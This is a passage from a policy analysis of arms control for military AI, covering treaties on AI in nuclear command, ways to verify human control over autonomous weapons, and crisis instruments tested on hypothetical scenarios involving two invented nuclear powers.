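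The protocol's humanitarian purpose also gives it different priorities from a treaty meant to prevent crises. The Red Cross would let autonomous weapons attack warships and radars because these are much less likely than a bus to be civilian objects when the strike happens. But they are some of the most dangerous targets in a confrontation between nuclear powers. An autonomous attack on a warship could start a war, and one on an early-warning radar could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. A treaty to prevent crises would probably restrict these attacks first.

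Binding rules could make a government more reluctant to report an accident promptly. A government that reports a malfunction under a voluntary arrangement admits a mistake, but under a treaty it might also be admitting a violation of international law, for which the other side could demand compensation. Its lawyers would have a reason to delay the report. The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing that a prompt report is not an admission of a breach.

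### A narrower treaty on nuclear command

Nuclear powers could instead write a short binding agreement on AI in nuclear command and control. It would need only a few signatures and would apply in peacetime. It could also take effect quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their agreement on nuclear accidents in 1971, and it took effect the same day.

Few people have proposed a binding agreement of this kind. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former officials and other public figures signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. Its organizers gave a ban on delegating nuclear launch authority to AI as one example. In 2021 CNAS suggested that nuclear powers agree to keep strict human control over launch decisions and give up uncrewed platforms for nuclear weapons, but presented these as confidence-building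 measures. No nuclear-armed government appears to have proposed a treaty on the subject.

An agreement that only repeated the Lima statement would be more durable but add little protection, since software could still assess the warnings that reach a president. A more useful agreement might impose three duties. A person would have to decide on any launch after a warning arrives, which would rule out a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system. An officer would have to check each warning against a second source before passing it on. Each side would have to refrain from interfering with the other's nuclear command networks, by AI or any other means. Kahl has proposed a narrower version of this last duty.

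Each duty would meet resistance. The United States and Russia voted against even a non-binding UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. Russia is also developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and would probably reject any rule against uncrewed platforms. China might ask for something in return. In 2024 it proposed that the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty promise each other never to use nuclear weapons first, which the United States has long refused to do. The parties would also find it hard to monitor compliance inside a command center.

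The case for a binding treaty is strongest where both sides already want the same thing. No government gains from a false alarm in its rival's warning system, so neither side would give up much by accepting a duty to check warnings. A treaty could also create a commission to handle complaints, as New START did. The Lima statement has no such body.

The two countries could begin with such an agreement and invite others later, so a Russian refusal need not stop them. The United States would usually join through a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president might be able to use an executive agreement instead, without a Senate vote, but a successor could abandon it more easily. Even a ratified treaty is not permanent. In 2002, after giving the required six months' notice, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile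 defenses for 30 years.

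## How compliance could be checked

Compliance with any treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to check because a drone under human control can look exactly the same as one under software control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, notes that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people normally operate remotely. The programming isn't rare either, since hobbyists have built paintball turrets that choose and shoot their own targets.

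Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack on its own, because technicians could load different software within hours of an inspection. Armed forces would also be unwilling to let inspectors read the software, because a rival that knew how a drone recognizes targets could learn to fool it.

### Enough transparency, but not too much

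*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this kind of secrecy is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but what inspectors learn can also help their own country win a war. A government that is complying may therefore still refuse inspections.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion.

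Coe and Vaynman's model has two countries. Country B could secretly try to build a prohibited weapon, and country A monitors it. A deal with inspections is possible only if it meets two requirements:

Transparency: δ[λ + (1 − λ)τ]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

Security: 1 + δM − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The table defines the symbols, some shortened from the original, and gives invented values for an example. One point is the value of everything the two countries dispute in one period, so if δ is 0.9, the whole future is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 points.

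| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight of the next period relative to the current one | 0.9 |
| λ | Chance that one period of cheating produces the weapon | 0.2 |
| k | Cost to B of trying for one period | 0.36 |
| τ | Chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded | Varies |
| N | B's value in a conflict once it has the weapon | 8 |
| C | B's value if it expels the inspectors but fails to get the weapon | 4 |
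| M | A's value in a conflict if it uses what inspectors learned | 5 + g |
| P | B's value in that same conflict | 4 − g |
| S | What the deal saves the two countries compared with conflict (10 − M − P) | 1 |
| g | Military advantage that inspections give A at B's expense | Varies |

The transparency requirement compares what B expects to lose by cheating with what it expects to gain. The security requirement adds what A could gain by exploiting the inspectors' knowledge to what B could gain by expelling them and building the weapon. If the sum exceeds 10 points, no division of the disputed issues would keep both countries in the deal.

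With the example's values, the requirements simplify to τ ≥ 0.25 + 0.25g and g ≤ 0.6. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on how much else the inspectors learn while looking for violations.

| | Inspectors learn little else (g = τ) | Inspectors learn twice as much (g = 2τ) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance of detection that deters B from cheating | 33% | 50% |
| Highest chance of detection that is safe for B | 60% | 30% |
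| Acceptable monitoring | Anything from 33% to 60% | None |

In the right-hand column, the two countries end up in an arms race or a war, although both would prefer a deal. More inspections would not help, because B already finds the necessary level of inspection too dangerous.

Negotiators can sometimes avoid this problem by changing what inspectors see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it could not accept such inspections of its own factories. The 1987 treaty instead relied on narrower inspections. According to Fujimoto and Benz, two Soviet missiles, only one of them banned, looked identical from outside, so experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads emitted. In the model's terms, such a device raises τ without raising g much.

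Fujimoto and Benz see no equivalent for AI. Inspectors can measure neutrons against an objective standard, but methods for reading a neural network's inner workings do not yet give results that all experts would accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) adds that AI could make monitoring more dangerous for the inspected country, because software can infer military secrets from harmless-looking records. A country might also fear what future software could extract from data it hands over today. Daley proposes "filterability," meaning that a monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the inspectors kept.

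Governments also have to decide how much certainty is enough, even with better instruments. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical calculation. The governments failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

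### Why AI is a hard case

How much inspectors learn by accident depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, describe a technology by two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and it affects how much monitoring a deal needs. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, and it affects how many other secrets an inspector might see.

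| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use is easy to recognize | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits that satellites could verify | Warships: the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930, which had no inspections |
| Military use is hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections, but mostly at isolated plants | Anti-satellite weapons: repeated talks from 1978 to 1989, with no ban |

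A technology can become easier to control, as long-range missiles did. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, but in 1972 they agreed to limit the missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe stress that missiles and spacecraft shared rockets and launch pads in the 1960s, whereas by the 1970s missiles sat in underground silos. Both changes would have made cheating easier to detect.

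Limits on anti-satellite weapons became harder to verify as spacecraft got better at maneuvering, because a vehicle that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that the Shuttle was harmless without exposing secrets.

Limits on military AI, like limits on anti-satellite weapons, are hard to verify because of what Kahl calls AI's "double-distinguishability problem": military software is hard to tell from civilian software, and drones that use AI are hard to tell from those that don't. A treaty that requires human control adds a third difficulty, since two drones with the same AI may differ only in whether a person has to approve an attack. According to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, some attack drones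 switch between these two modes depending on the mission.

Software also changes the values in Coe and Vaynman's model. Building a battleship took years, so a country that cheated risked discovery throughout. But if a military already has suitable drones and tested software, switching to autonomous attack costs almost nothing (k is close to zero) and is nearly certain to work (λ is close to one). Both values make cheating more tempting.

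Much recent research on verification concerns large-scale AI development rather than weapons. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) covers rules for large-scale development and deployment, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) leaves autonomous weapons to other work. Large data centers are easier to monitor than autonomous weapons because of their size, their power use and the thousands of specialized chips they contain, but inspectors could not learn from counting those chips whether a drone waits for permission to fire.

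### Records of human decisions

Altmann proposes checking a drone's actions after an attack, because inspectors can't establish in advance what it will do. The idea dates from a 2013 paper he wrote with the physicist Mark Gubrud. A treaty would require a responsible person to control every attack by an uncrewed weapon, and the attacking military to keep proof of that control.

A "black box" at the control station would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the names of the operator and commander. Another on the drone would record when it fired. The military would keep both recordings, but a "glass box" beside each black box would store a digital fingerprint of its recording, and an international organization would collect the fingerprints. Immediately after the attack, the drone would also store the fingerprint of the control station's recording,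 as evidence that the drone and the station were in contact.

Months later, when the recordings no longer mattered to the fighting, the organization would request some of them and check that they matched the fingerprints. It could choose attacks at random or follow up suspicions. If 20 of a military's 1,000 attacks lacked human control, examining 100 at random would give the organization about an 88% chance of picking at least one of the 20.

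That calculation holds only if the violation is visible in the recording. A military could stage a recording from the start, with an operator who presses a button at every software prompt. Video would at least show how long the operator looked at each target, which would help expose nominal control.

A military could also leave an attack out of the records. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), which concerns AI agents in general, describes a log in which each entry depends on the earlier ones, so changing an old entry invalidates those that follow. This protects entries already in the log but can't reveal an attack that nobody entered. The victim could reveal the omission by asking for the recording of a particular strike. If the drone's owner had no recording, that would itself be a violation.

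*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a similar chain for civilian systems that ties every software action and human approval to a registered cryptographic key. An assessor could then see whose key was used to approve an action. But if a program had access to an officer's key, its approvals would look the same as the officer's.

Altmann acknowledges that researchers still need to study cheating systematically, and the scheme needs development and testing. It also suits wars better than crises, because recordings that arrive after several months are too late to ease tensions, and a drone that has never fired has no attack to record. Altmann suggests that militaries could start using such records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the fingerprints. Two navies could adapt the scheme to peacetime by recording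 every close approach to the other's ships and releasing the recording within hours of an incident.

### Staffing, procedures and hardware

Inspectors could also look at the people who operate a weapon. Kallenborn points out that a military has to fit any autonomous weapon into its doctrine, training and staffing. If a unit flew 400 armed drones at once but had only 20 qualified operators, each operator would have to supervise 20 drones, and inspectors could reasonably ask how anyone approved each attack.

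Such an inspection would show whether human control was feasible, but not whether anyone exercised it. A government could train enough operators to pass the inspection and write a manual that requires approval, then issue different orders in a war. A rival could also learn from honest staffing records how many drones the unit could use in a battle, so even this less intrusive inspection carries a security risk.

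Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, are more optimistic. They would combine routine inspections of the places where militaries develop, test and store remotely operated weapons with each country's own intelligence. They expect that intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to threaten a rival strategically. This is plausible for a program involving thousands of people, since some of them might talk, but a crisis could start with a single drone.

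*AI Verification*, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes inspecting a weapon's hardware to see whether it contains AI chips and which functions they control. Inspectors could also keep a fingerprint of the approved software and compare it with the installed software on later visits. A match would show that the software was unchanged at the time of the inspection, but technicians could have loaded other software between visits and then restored the approved version.

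A drone can operate autonomously without an AI chip. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the late 1980s, finds and attacks radars using simple tracking functions. Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip a strong sign that a drone cannot operate autonomously, but inspectors who looked only for modern chips might clear a weapon like the Harpy.

A more ambitious idea is to build verification into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that devices designed for data centers might be adapted to give assurances about how a drone makes decisions. If the devices only verified compliance rather than enforcing it, a government could stop them and break its commitments at any moment. The arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and each could respond in kind when the other did this. But a military would have to accept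 a treaty device inside its weapons, and its engineers would worry about what else the device might transmit.

### Limits on what outsiders can see

Negotiators could set limits on features that anyone can observe instead of on software. Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed drones would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays, guns and the attachment points for weapons. But about 40 countries already own armed drones and will not give them up soon.

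Limits on numbers, size or range would be more realistic. They would apply to every drone of a given type, whether a person or software controls it, so inspectors would not need to know how it chooses targets. A limit on range could keep land-based armed drones from reaching a rival's missile silos, and a limit on numbers would reduce the damage from a faulty software update.

These limits work best for large craft. A shipyard can't easily hide a fleet of uncrewed warships, just as the great powers could not hide battleships between the world wars. Small drones are easier to hide. Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have each built more than a million, and a government could keep thousands in ordinary warehouses. It could also arm civilian models or add a larger battery to exceed the permitted range.

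Limits on visible features also restrict drones that people control properly, so militaries would have to give up a lot to restrain software. A military that relies on remotely operated drones would probably accept such limits only for a few dangerous types or in particular areas, such as the waters around a rival's submarine bases.

### Examination after an incident

Investigators can examine a crashed drone directly, and Kallenborn recommends recovering its flight logs, images and video and tracing its parts. A drone with no means of receiving commands, like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia, almost certainly acted on its own.

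Drones' behavior can also suggest that they are autonomous, for example when one responds faster than any person could or when hundreds adapt together to unexpected events. But large numbers of drones can also fly programmed routes without anyone steering them, and a quick response might come from an operator who had already decided to fire. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out such false alarms, but they note that frequent ones make a deal harder to sustain because a country may be punished even if it complies.

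A military that wanted to hide its use of autonomy could install an antenna it never used, encrypt the logs or make the drone destroy itself. Even without such tricks, a case can remain unresolved for years. In 2021 a United Nations report alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defense industry agency denied that anyone had used the drone this way but acknowledged that Turkish systems were capable of it.

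Kallenborn thinks examination after the fact could deter the worst uses of autonomous weapons, but does not expect it to stop all use. In a crisis, it would help only if both sides were willing to wait for the results. A joint team might get them to wait, provided the two governments had already agreed on its members and on who would keep the wreckage.

### When an agreement can do without verification

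In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. They found that nearly 40% had no form of oversight, and they consider such agreements fragile. Governments concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, so a verified agreement on military AI could take a long time to reach.

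An agreement can last without inspectors if each side is better off keeping it even when no one is watching. In Coe and Vaynman's model, B would not build the weapon even without a deal if the cost of the attempt exceeded its expected gain, or k > δλ(N − C). In the numerical example, B wants the weapon because the expected gain is 0.72 and the cost is only 0.36. If the weapon raised B's value in a conflict to 5 instead of 8, the expected gain would fall to 0.18 and B would not build it.

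Coe and Vaynman set aside the case of a country that does not want a weapon, since it needs no treaty to stop it. But an agreement can still prevent a crisis by letting a rival know what to expect. The captains of two approaching ships both want to avoid a collision, and a rule about which way to turn helps them even though neither would gain by breaking it.

The danger is misjudging what the other side wants. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and joined the 1972 convention, which banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union also joined, then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. Observers could not tell from the two signatures how differently the countries valued the weapons.

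Fear of retaliation can lead states to keep an agreement they are tempted to break. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons but not their possession, and had no inspectors. Britain and Germany both held large stocks in the Second World War but did not use them against each other in battle, partly because each expected the other to reply in kind. The threat of retaliation works when a violation is easy to see, the victim can respond and a single violation does not decide the war.

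Encounter rules for drones come close to meeting those conditions. A crew can measure whether a drone keeps its distance, and a navy whose drones come too close can expect other navies' drones to do the same. It is harder to observe whether a person approves any use of weapons in peacetime, but a navy that wants to avoid war gains little by letting its drones fire without approval. During a war, the same navy might lose ships while its operators deliberated. It could switch to autonomous attack very easily, so it would be unlikely to keep its promise of human approval without verification.

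Human control over nuclear launch is easier to sustain, because leaders are reluctant to give up that decision and their rivals know it. Leaders become less reluctant if they fear that an enemy first strike would kill everyone who could order a response. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system because of this fear.

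## Choosing an instrument for a given crisis

How much time a crisis leaves largely determines which instruments can help. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study requested by the US Congress, distinguishes decisions that leaders must make within hours or a few days from those they must make within minutes. The two cases below differ in the same way. Both involve two imaginary nuclear powers, Aldonia and Brevia, which distrust each other but are not at war.

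### A collision, with days to respond

An uncrewed Aldonian patrol vessel rams a Brevian supply ship in waters that both countries claim. The collision injures two Brevian sailors and damages the ship, which stays afloat. The supply ship's captain cannot tell whether the patrol vessel malfunctioned or someone steered it.

Encounter rules are the first instrument to help. If the two navies had agreed that uncrewed vessels must stay 500 meters away from crewed ships, the captain could use radar records to show that the vessel broke the rule, without having to prove why. The rules could also set a deadline for Brevia to return the vessel after capturing it. Without such rules, the two governments would rely on the international collision regulations, which require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing. Lawyers disagree about whether cameras and microphones meet this requirement.

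An incident channel is useful within the first few hours. In the exchange that Sisson opened, Colin Kahl proposes standard procedures for communicating when an AI-enabled platform has unintended effects. Under such a procedure, an Aldonian duty officer could report that the vessel is Aldonia's, that its operators have ordered it to stop and that the cause is under investigation. An embassy could deliver the same message by evening, so the channel saves only a few hours, but those hours may matter if a video of the collision is spreading and politicians are about to promise a response.

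Confidence-building measures help over the following days. If Aldonia had announced the patrol and explained what its vessels do when they lose contact, Brevian investigators could compare that description with what happened. Sun Chenghao suggests using unintended escalation in contested waters as a test case for joint exercises, which would let officers from both navies rehearse their response.

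A joint declaration on human control would contribute little, because the vessel used no weapon. Brevia could quote the declaration when asking who was supervising the vessel, but Aldonia would not have to answer.

A treaty could require Aldonia to pay for the damage and set up a commission to hear both countries' disputes about it. Aldonia might refuse to take part if doing so implied that the waters belonged to Brevia. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 solved this problem by providing that nothing done under it supports or weakens a territorial claim. A similar clause could let the two navies discuss the collision without addressing who owns the waters.

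The governments could also settle the matter informally. The standoff near Hainan in 2001 ended with a letter in which the American ambassador said the United States was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. China presented the letter to its public as an apology, the United States denied it was one, and the American crew went home. Such ambiguity can end a dispute, but it doesn't give the two navies a rule for their next encounter.

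### An intruder, with minutes to respond

In the second case, Brevian technicians discover an AI agent in the network that carries data from their nuclear early-warning satellites. They don't know who sent the agent. Brevia could spend weeks investigating if that were all that had happened, but at the same moment the network transmits a warning that Aldonia has launched missiles. The warning may be real, or the agent may have fabricated it.

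An intercontinental missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the continental United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*. Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, estimates how the US government would use that time:

- Minute 1: satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines.
- Minute 4: warning teams report how confident they are that the attack is real.
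- Minutes 4 to 9: officials notify the president and connect the advisers they can reach.
- Minutes 9 to 10: a commander briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses.
- Minutes 10 to 15: ground radars detect the missiles in flight.
- Minute 17: the president gives an order, if there is to be one.
- Minutes 22 to 27: American land-based missiles leave their silos.
- Minutes 27 to 30: the first Russian warheads explode.

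Suppose Brevia works at the same speed and discovers the agent at minute 4. Its leader wants to ask Aldonia whether it has launched anything. The table compares three arrangements, using assumed times for each step.

As in the earlier estimates, the question takes 60 minutes over an ordinary hotline to reach someone who can act on it, and 20 minutes with a form that both sides have prepared in advance. The answer takes another 45 minutes over the hotline and 5 with the form. In the third arrangement, duty officers on both sides may also send and answer the form without asking for approval, over a link that takes one minute in each direction. In all three arrangements, Aldonia needs 5 minutes to check its own forces.

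| Step | Ordinary hotline | Prepared form | Prepared form and authorized duty officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: Brevia assesses the warning and finds the agent | Minute 4 | Minute 4 | Minute 4 |
| Attribution: Brevia learns who controls the agent | Not finished | Not finished | Not finished |
| Contact: the question reaches someone who can act on it | Minute 64 | Minute 24 | Minute 5 |
| Reply: Aldonia finishes checking its forces | Minute 69 | Minute 29 | Minute 10 |
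| Reply: the answer reaches Brevia's leader | Minute 114 | Minute 34 | Minute 11 |
| Decision: time left before minute 17 | None | None | 6 minutes |

A prepared form saves more than an hour, but the answer still arrives after the warheads would have landed. The exchange is fast enough only if duty officers have the authority to act. No agreement can make attribution quick, so Brevia must be able to ask its question before it knows whose agent it has found. The 1989 American–Soviet procedure for interference with command networks allowed this.

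The actual time available may be shorter than six minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites estimates that a US president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. NTI, a Washington organization that works on nuclear risks, puts the time for weighing options at two or three minutes at best. Aldonia's answer could still arrive in time, but the leader would have to consider it along with everything else.

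If the missiles came from a submarine, there might be no time to exchange messages. Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated in *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* that submarine missiles on unusually low flight paths could arrive in about the time it takes to launch land-based missiles. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the American coast would probably escape detection.

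#### What an answer is worth

Aldonia would say it had launched nothing whether or not that was true, so Brevia's leader also needs evidence from another source. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) explains that the American warning system compares data from infrared satellites and ground radars, which work on different physical principles. An agent that had corrupted the satellite data would have to corrupt the radar data too. The radars report between minutes 10 and 15, about when Aldonia's answer arrives, but Knight-Boyle notes that a president under time pressure might order a launch before then.

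A duty to check every warning against a second source would therefore probably help Brevia more than a faster hotline. Aldonia's answer could still provide information that radar cannot. For example, if Aldonia had found the same agent in its own network, a third party would be a more likely culprit.

The deadline at minute 17 applies only if Brevia wants to fire its land-based missiles before they can be destroyed. In Blair's timeline, American submarines begin launching at minutes 35 to 40, after the first warheads have landed. A leader who trusts the submarines to survive can wait to see whether anything explodes. Chambers and colleagues recommend making nuclear forces and their communications more survivable, partly to reduce the pressure to launch early. But they advise keeping the option of prompt launch, because a president might need it in extreme circumstances and because they think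 it helps deter attack.

Making forces more survivable requires no agreement with a rival, so it is easier than any diplomatic instrument. But an intruder in the network can undermine this approach if the leader fears losing contact with the submarines.

Chinese leaders may increasingly face the same deadlines. A Pentagon report quoted in Erickson (2025) says that China's satellites can detect a missile within about 90 seconds and that an alert can reach a command center in three to four minutes. According to The Washington Times (2025), the report also says China has made progress toward being able to launch its own missiles on warning. China traditionally planned to absorb a first strike before retaliating, which left more time to discover a false alarm.

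The remaining instruments do little once the countdown to a decision has begun. A declaration that a person must decide on nuclear use gives that person no extra time. A launch notice could identify a real launch as a test, but it could not explain a fabricated launch. A pledge to stay out of each other's nuclear networks might prevent the intrusion. If Brevia found an agent anyway, its reaction would depend on whether it believed that Aldonia kept its promises. If it did, it would suspect someone else. Otherwise, it would see the agent as proof of hostile intent.

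### The instruments compared

The table summarizes how the instruments differ in general, based on the agreements described so far. Individual agreements can depart from these patterns.

| Instrument | Time to conclude | Precision | Ease of checking | Durability across changes of government | Number of parties | Use during the crisis itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint declaration | One meeting, after weeks or months of preparation | Usually low | Low for human control | Low: a successor can drop it | Two to several dozen | Something to quote, but no procedure |
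| Confidence-building measure | Months to years | High for notices with dates and numbers | High for exercises and launches, low for test methods | Medium: depends on whether both sides still value it | Two to several dozen | Earlier notices help explain what a rival is doing |
| Encounter rules | Four years for the 1972 agreement | Medium, or high with fixed distances | High: crews can measure | High if binding and useful to both | Usually two | Guide crews in the first minutes |
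| Hotline or incident channel | Eight months for the 1963 hotline | High for equipment, often low for what triggers its use | High: operators can send test messages | High for the equipment, uncertain for the willingness to answer | Usually two | Carries questions, warnings and explanations |
| Binding treaty | Usually years | Low to high | Depends on what it limits | High, although states can withdraw | Two to nearly all states | Little, unless it sets procedures in advance |

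For the collision, a government would look first at the column on ease of checking, because it has time to examine evidence and needs facts that both sides accept. For the intruder, it would look at the last column. Speed of negotiation matters before either crisis, and treaties are generally the slowest to negotiate. *Why are some international agreements informal?* (Lipson, 1991) examines why governments so often choose informal agreements instead.

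### Why governments choose informal agreements

Lipson, in an article reprinted in *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg, 2007), gives four reasons for choosing an informal agreement over a treaty. Governments may want to avoid a formal and visible pledge, avoid ratification, keep the ability to change the terms, or reach an agreement quickly. The Limited Test Ban Treaty took eight years to complete, and the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) took seven and then failed to win ratification in the US Senate. In the Cuban missile crisis, by contrast, Kennedy accepted the main terms of Khrushchev's letter the day after Khrushchev sent it, and they made their bargain through letters and a secret oral promise.

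Informal agreements also have drawbacks. Lipson describes how Western European governments secretly helped the United States restrict exports to the Soviet bloc after the Second World War. Congress, unaware of this, passed a law to cut off aid to allies that refused to help. A secret or vague understanding on military AI could fail in the same way. If two presidents agree that a person must approve certain attacks but publish nothing, the officers who program patrol drones may never learn of the agreement.

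Lipson argues that a treaty does not truly bind a state, because no court can force a government to obey. A treaty works by putting the government's reputation at stake, so breaking it does more harm to that reputation than breaking an informal promise. This harm matters less to a government that cares mainly about the immediate future.

Suppose a government would gain 5 points now by breaking an agreement but lose 1 point of trust in every later year. If it values each year at 90% of the one before, the lost trust is worth 9 points today, so it keeps the agreement. If war threatens and it values each year at only half the one before, the lost trust is worth 1 point, so it breaks the agreement. Treaties are therefore least reliable when war is close, as Lipson points out. In the case of the intruder, Brevia should rely on measures that serve both countries' immediate interests, such as confirming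 that no missiles are in the air, and expect little from a promise that Aldonia would gain by breaking.

The speed of technological change also affects the choice. Lipson argues that arms control treaties suited missiles because missiles took years to build and governments could anticipate them. Negotiators limited the treaties to known weapons and gave them expiration dates, so that neither side would be stuck with terms that a new weapon had made unfavorable. Developers can change military software overnight. By this reasoning, an agreement on AI should be informal or short, or should regulate behavior that stays relevant when the software changes, such as how close ships come to each other.

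Governments don't have to choose between a vague promise and a detailed treaty. Kenneth Abbott, Duncan Snidal and three other scholars, in an article whose abstract Simmons and Steinberg also include, separate three features that an agreement can have to different degrees:

- Obligation: how far the text legally binds the parties.
- Precision: how clearly it defines what they must do.
- Delegation: how much authority they give to a third party to interpret the rules, settle disputes or write further rules.

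The 2024 statement in Lima was low on legal obligation, precision and delegation to outside bodies. The 1972 naval agreement was legally binding, but it set no minimum distances and left complaints to the two navies. The 1988 agreement on launch notices was binding and precise. A voluntary code for uncrewed vessels would be precise but not binding if it specified distances in meters. The two countries could add delegation by having an outside organization store the digital fingerprints of the vessels' logs.

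Greater precision would help most in the collision, because the captain needs to know whether the vessel broke a rule. Delegation would help afterward if neither government trusted the other's investigation. Legal obligation would matter most if a new Aldonian government wanted to abandon the rules. None of the three would help with the intruder unless the procedure was already in place and officers had practiced it.

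### Which step should come first

The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue agree that the United States and China should cooperate on military AI, but not on where to begin. Sun thinks confidence-building measures and unofficial dialogue could lay the groundwork for binding arrangements. Kahl wants "no-regrets" measures now, even if neither side can verify them. Xiao Qian argues that the two countries must first rebuild basic trust. MacCarthy and Schonander propose exchanging technical methods without aiming for a treaty or even shared norms. Supporters of a treaty worry that voluntary commitments will take its place.

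#### Groundwork for a treaty

Sun's approach worked for outer space. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly welcomed statements by the United States and the Soviet Union that they did not intend to put nuclear weapons into orbit. In December it adopted a non-binding declaration of principles for activities in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made both legally binding.

It worked less well for the superpowers' general conduct. In May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, which was meant to describe how the two countries would behave toward each other. Lipson calls it vague and says it wrongly suggested that the United States accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions. In June 1973 the two governments added a promise to consult urgently if nuclear war threatened. Four months later, during a war in the Middle East, the United States raised its forces'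 alert level because it feared Soviet troops would intervene. The principles never became binding rules for such conflicts.

The space promise concerned a specific act that neither country had much reason to commit, whereas the Basic Principles covered behavior that both saw as having important advantages, and obscured their disagreement about it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway, and the Outer Space Treaty may be an example. A promise to check nuclear warnings resembles the space promise, while a general promise of responsible military AI is closer to the Basic Principles.

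One non-binding measure can also compete with another. *What does global military AI governance need?* (Javadi and Onderco, 2024) describes the first REAIM summit as a start toward the broad coalition that a future binding convention would need. The United States announced its own Political Declaration on the last day of the summit, which apparently surprised the organizers. They avoided mentioning it in the summit's text, apparently to keep the support of China and others. China did not endorse the texts of the next two summits, and the convention is no closer.

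#### Steps without regret

The 1963 hotline is good evidence for Kahl's approach because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on it without trusting each other, and neither gave up anything by installing teleprinters.

One side may regret a measure that the other would not. Kahl sees no downside to crisis communication, but Chinese officials who think it encourages American patrols do.

#### Trust and the security dilemma

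Xiao bases the argument for trust on the security dilemma, which the American political scientist John Herz described in 1950. States have no higher authority to protect them, and they cannot be sure of one another's intentions. When one state arms to protect itself, others feel threatened and respond, and all end up less secure.

Xiao illustrates the problem with American limits on chip exports. Washington says they protect its national security, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to contain China's development. No treaty or international authority governs AI, so neither government can rely on rules to restrain the other. Xiao recommends that each country define the areas in which it will not cooperate, stop expanding them, and begin cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as safety principles.

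The same dilemma could arise within minutes in the intruder case. Brevia might move its mobile missiles out of their bases so that Aldonia could not destroy them. Aldonia would see this and might conclude that Brevia was about to attack. Nobody could build trust at that point, but a message prepared in advance could explain the movement.

Argentina and Brazil provide the best case for building trust before signing a binding agreement. Both had secretive nuclear programs and a long rivalry, and both returned to civilian government in the 1980s. In 1985 their presidents issued a joint declaration on nuclear policy, and from 1987 they visited each other's once-secret uranium enrichment plants. In 1991 the two countries signed a binding agreement that created a joint inspectorate. But neither had nuclear weapons pointed at the other, and political change at home had made cooperation attractive.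 The United States and the Soviet Union reached their most useful crisis arrangements with much less trust.

Xiao has since moved closer to Kahl. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) suggests starting with designated emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, which could later grow into a formal crisis mechanism. Xiao still thinks official talks need a minimum of mutual confidence, and advises both governments not to announce new sanctions just before a meeting. That minimum seems a more realistic standard than basic trust, because a contact point can operate while the two countries disagree about almost everything else.

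#### Parallel restraint

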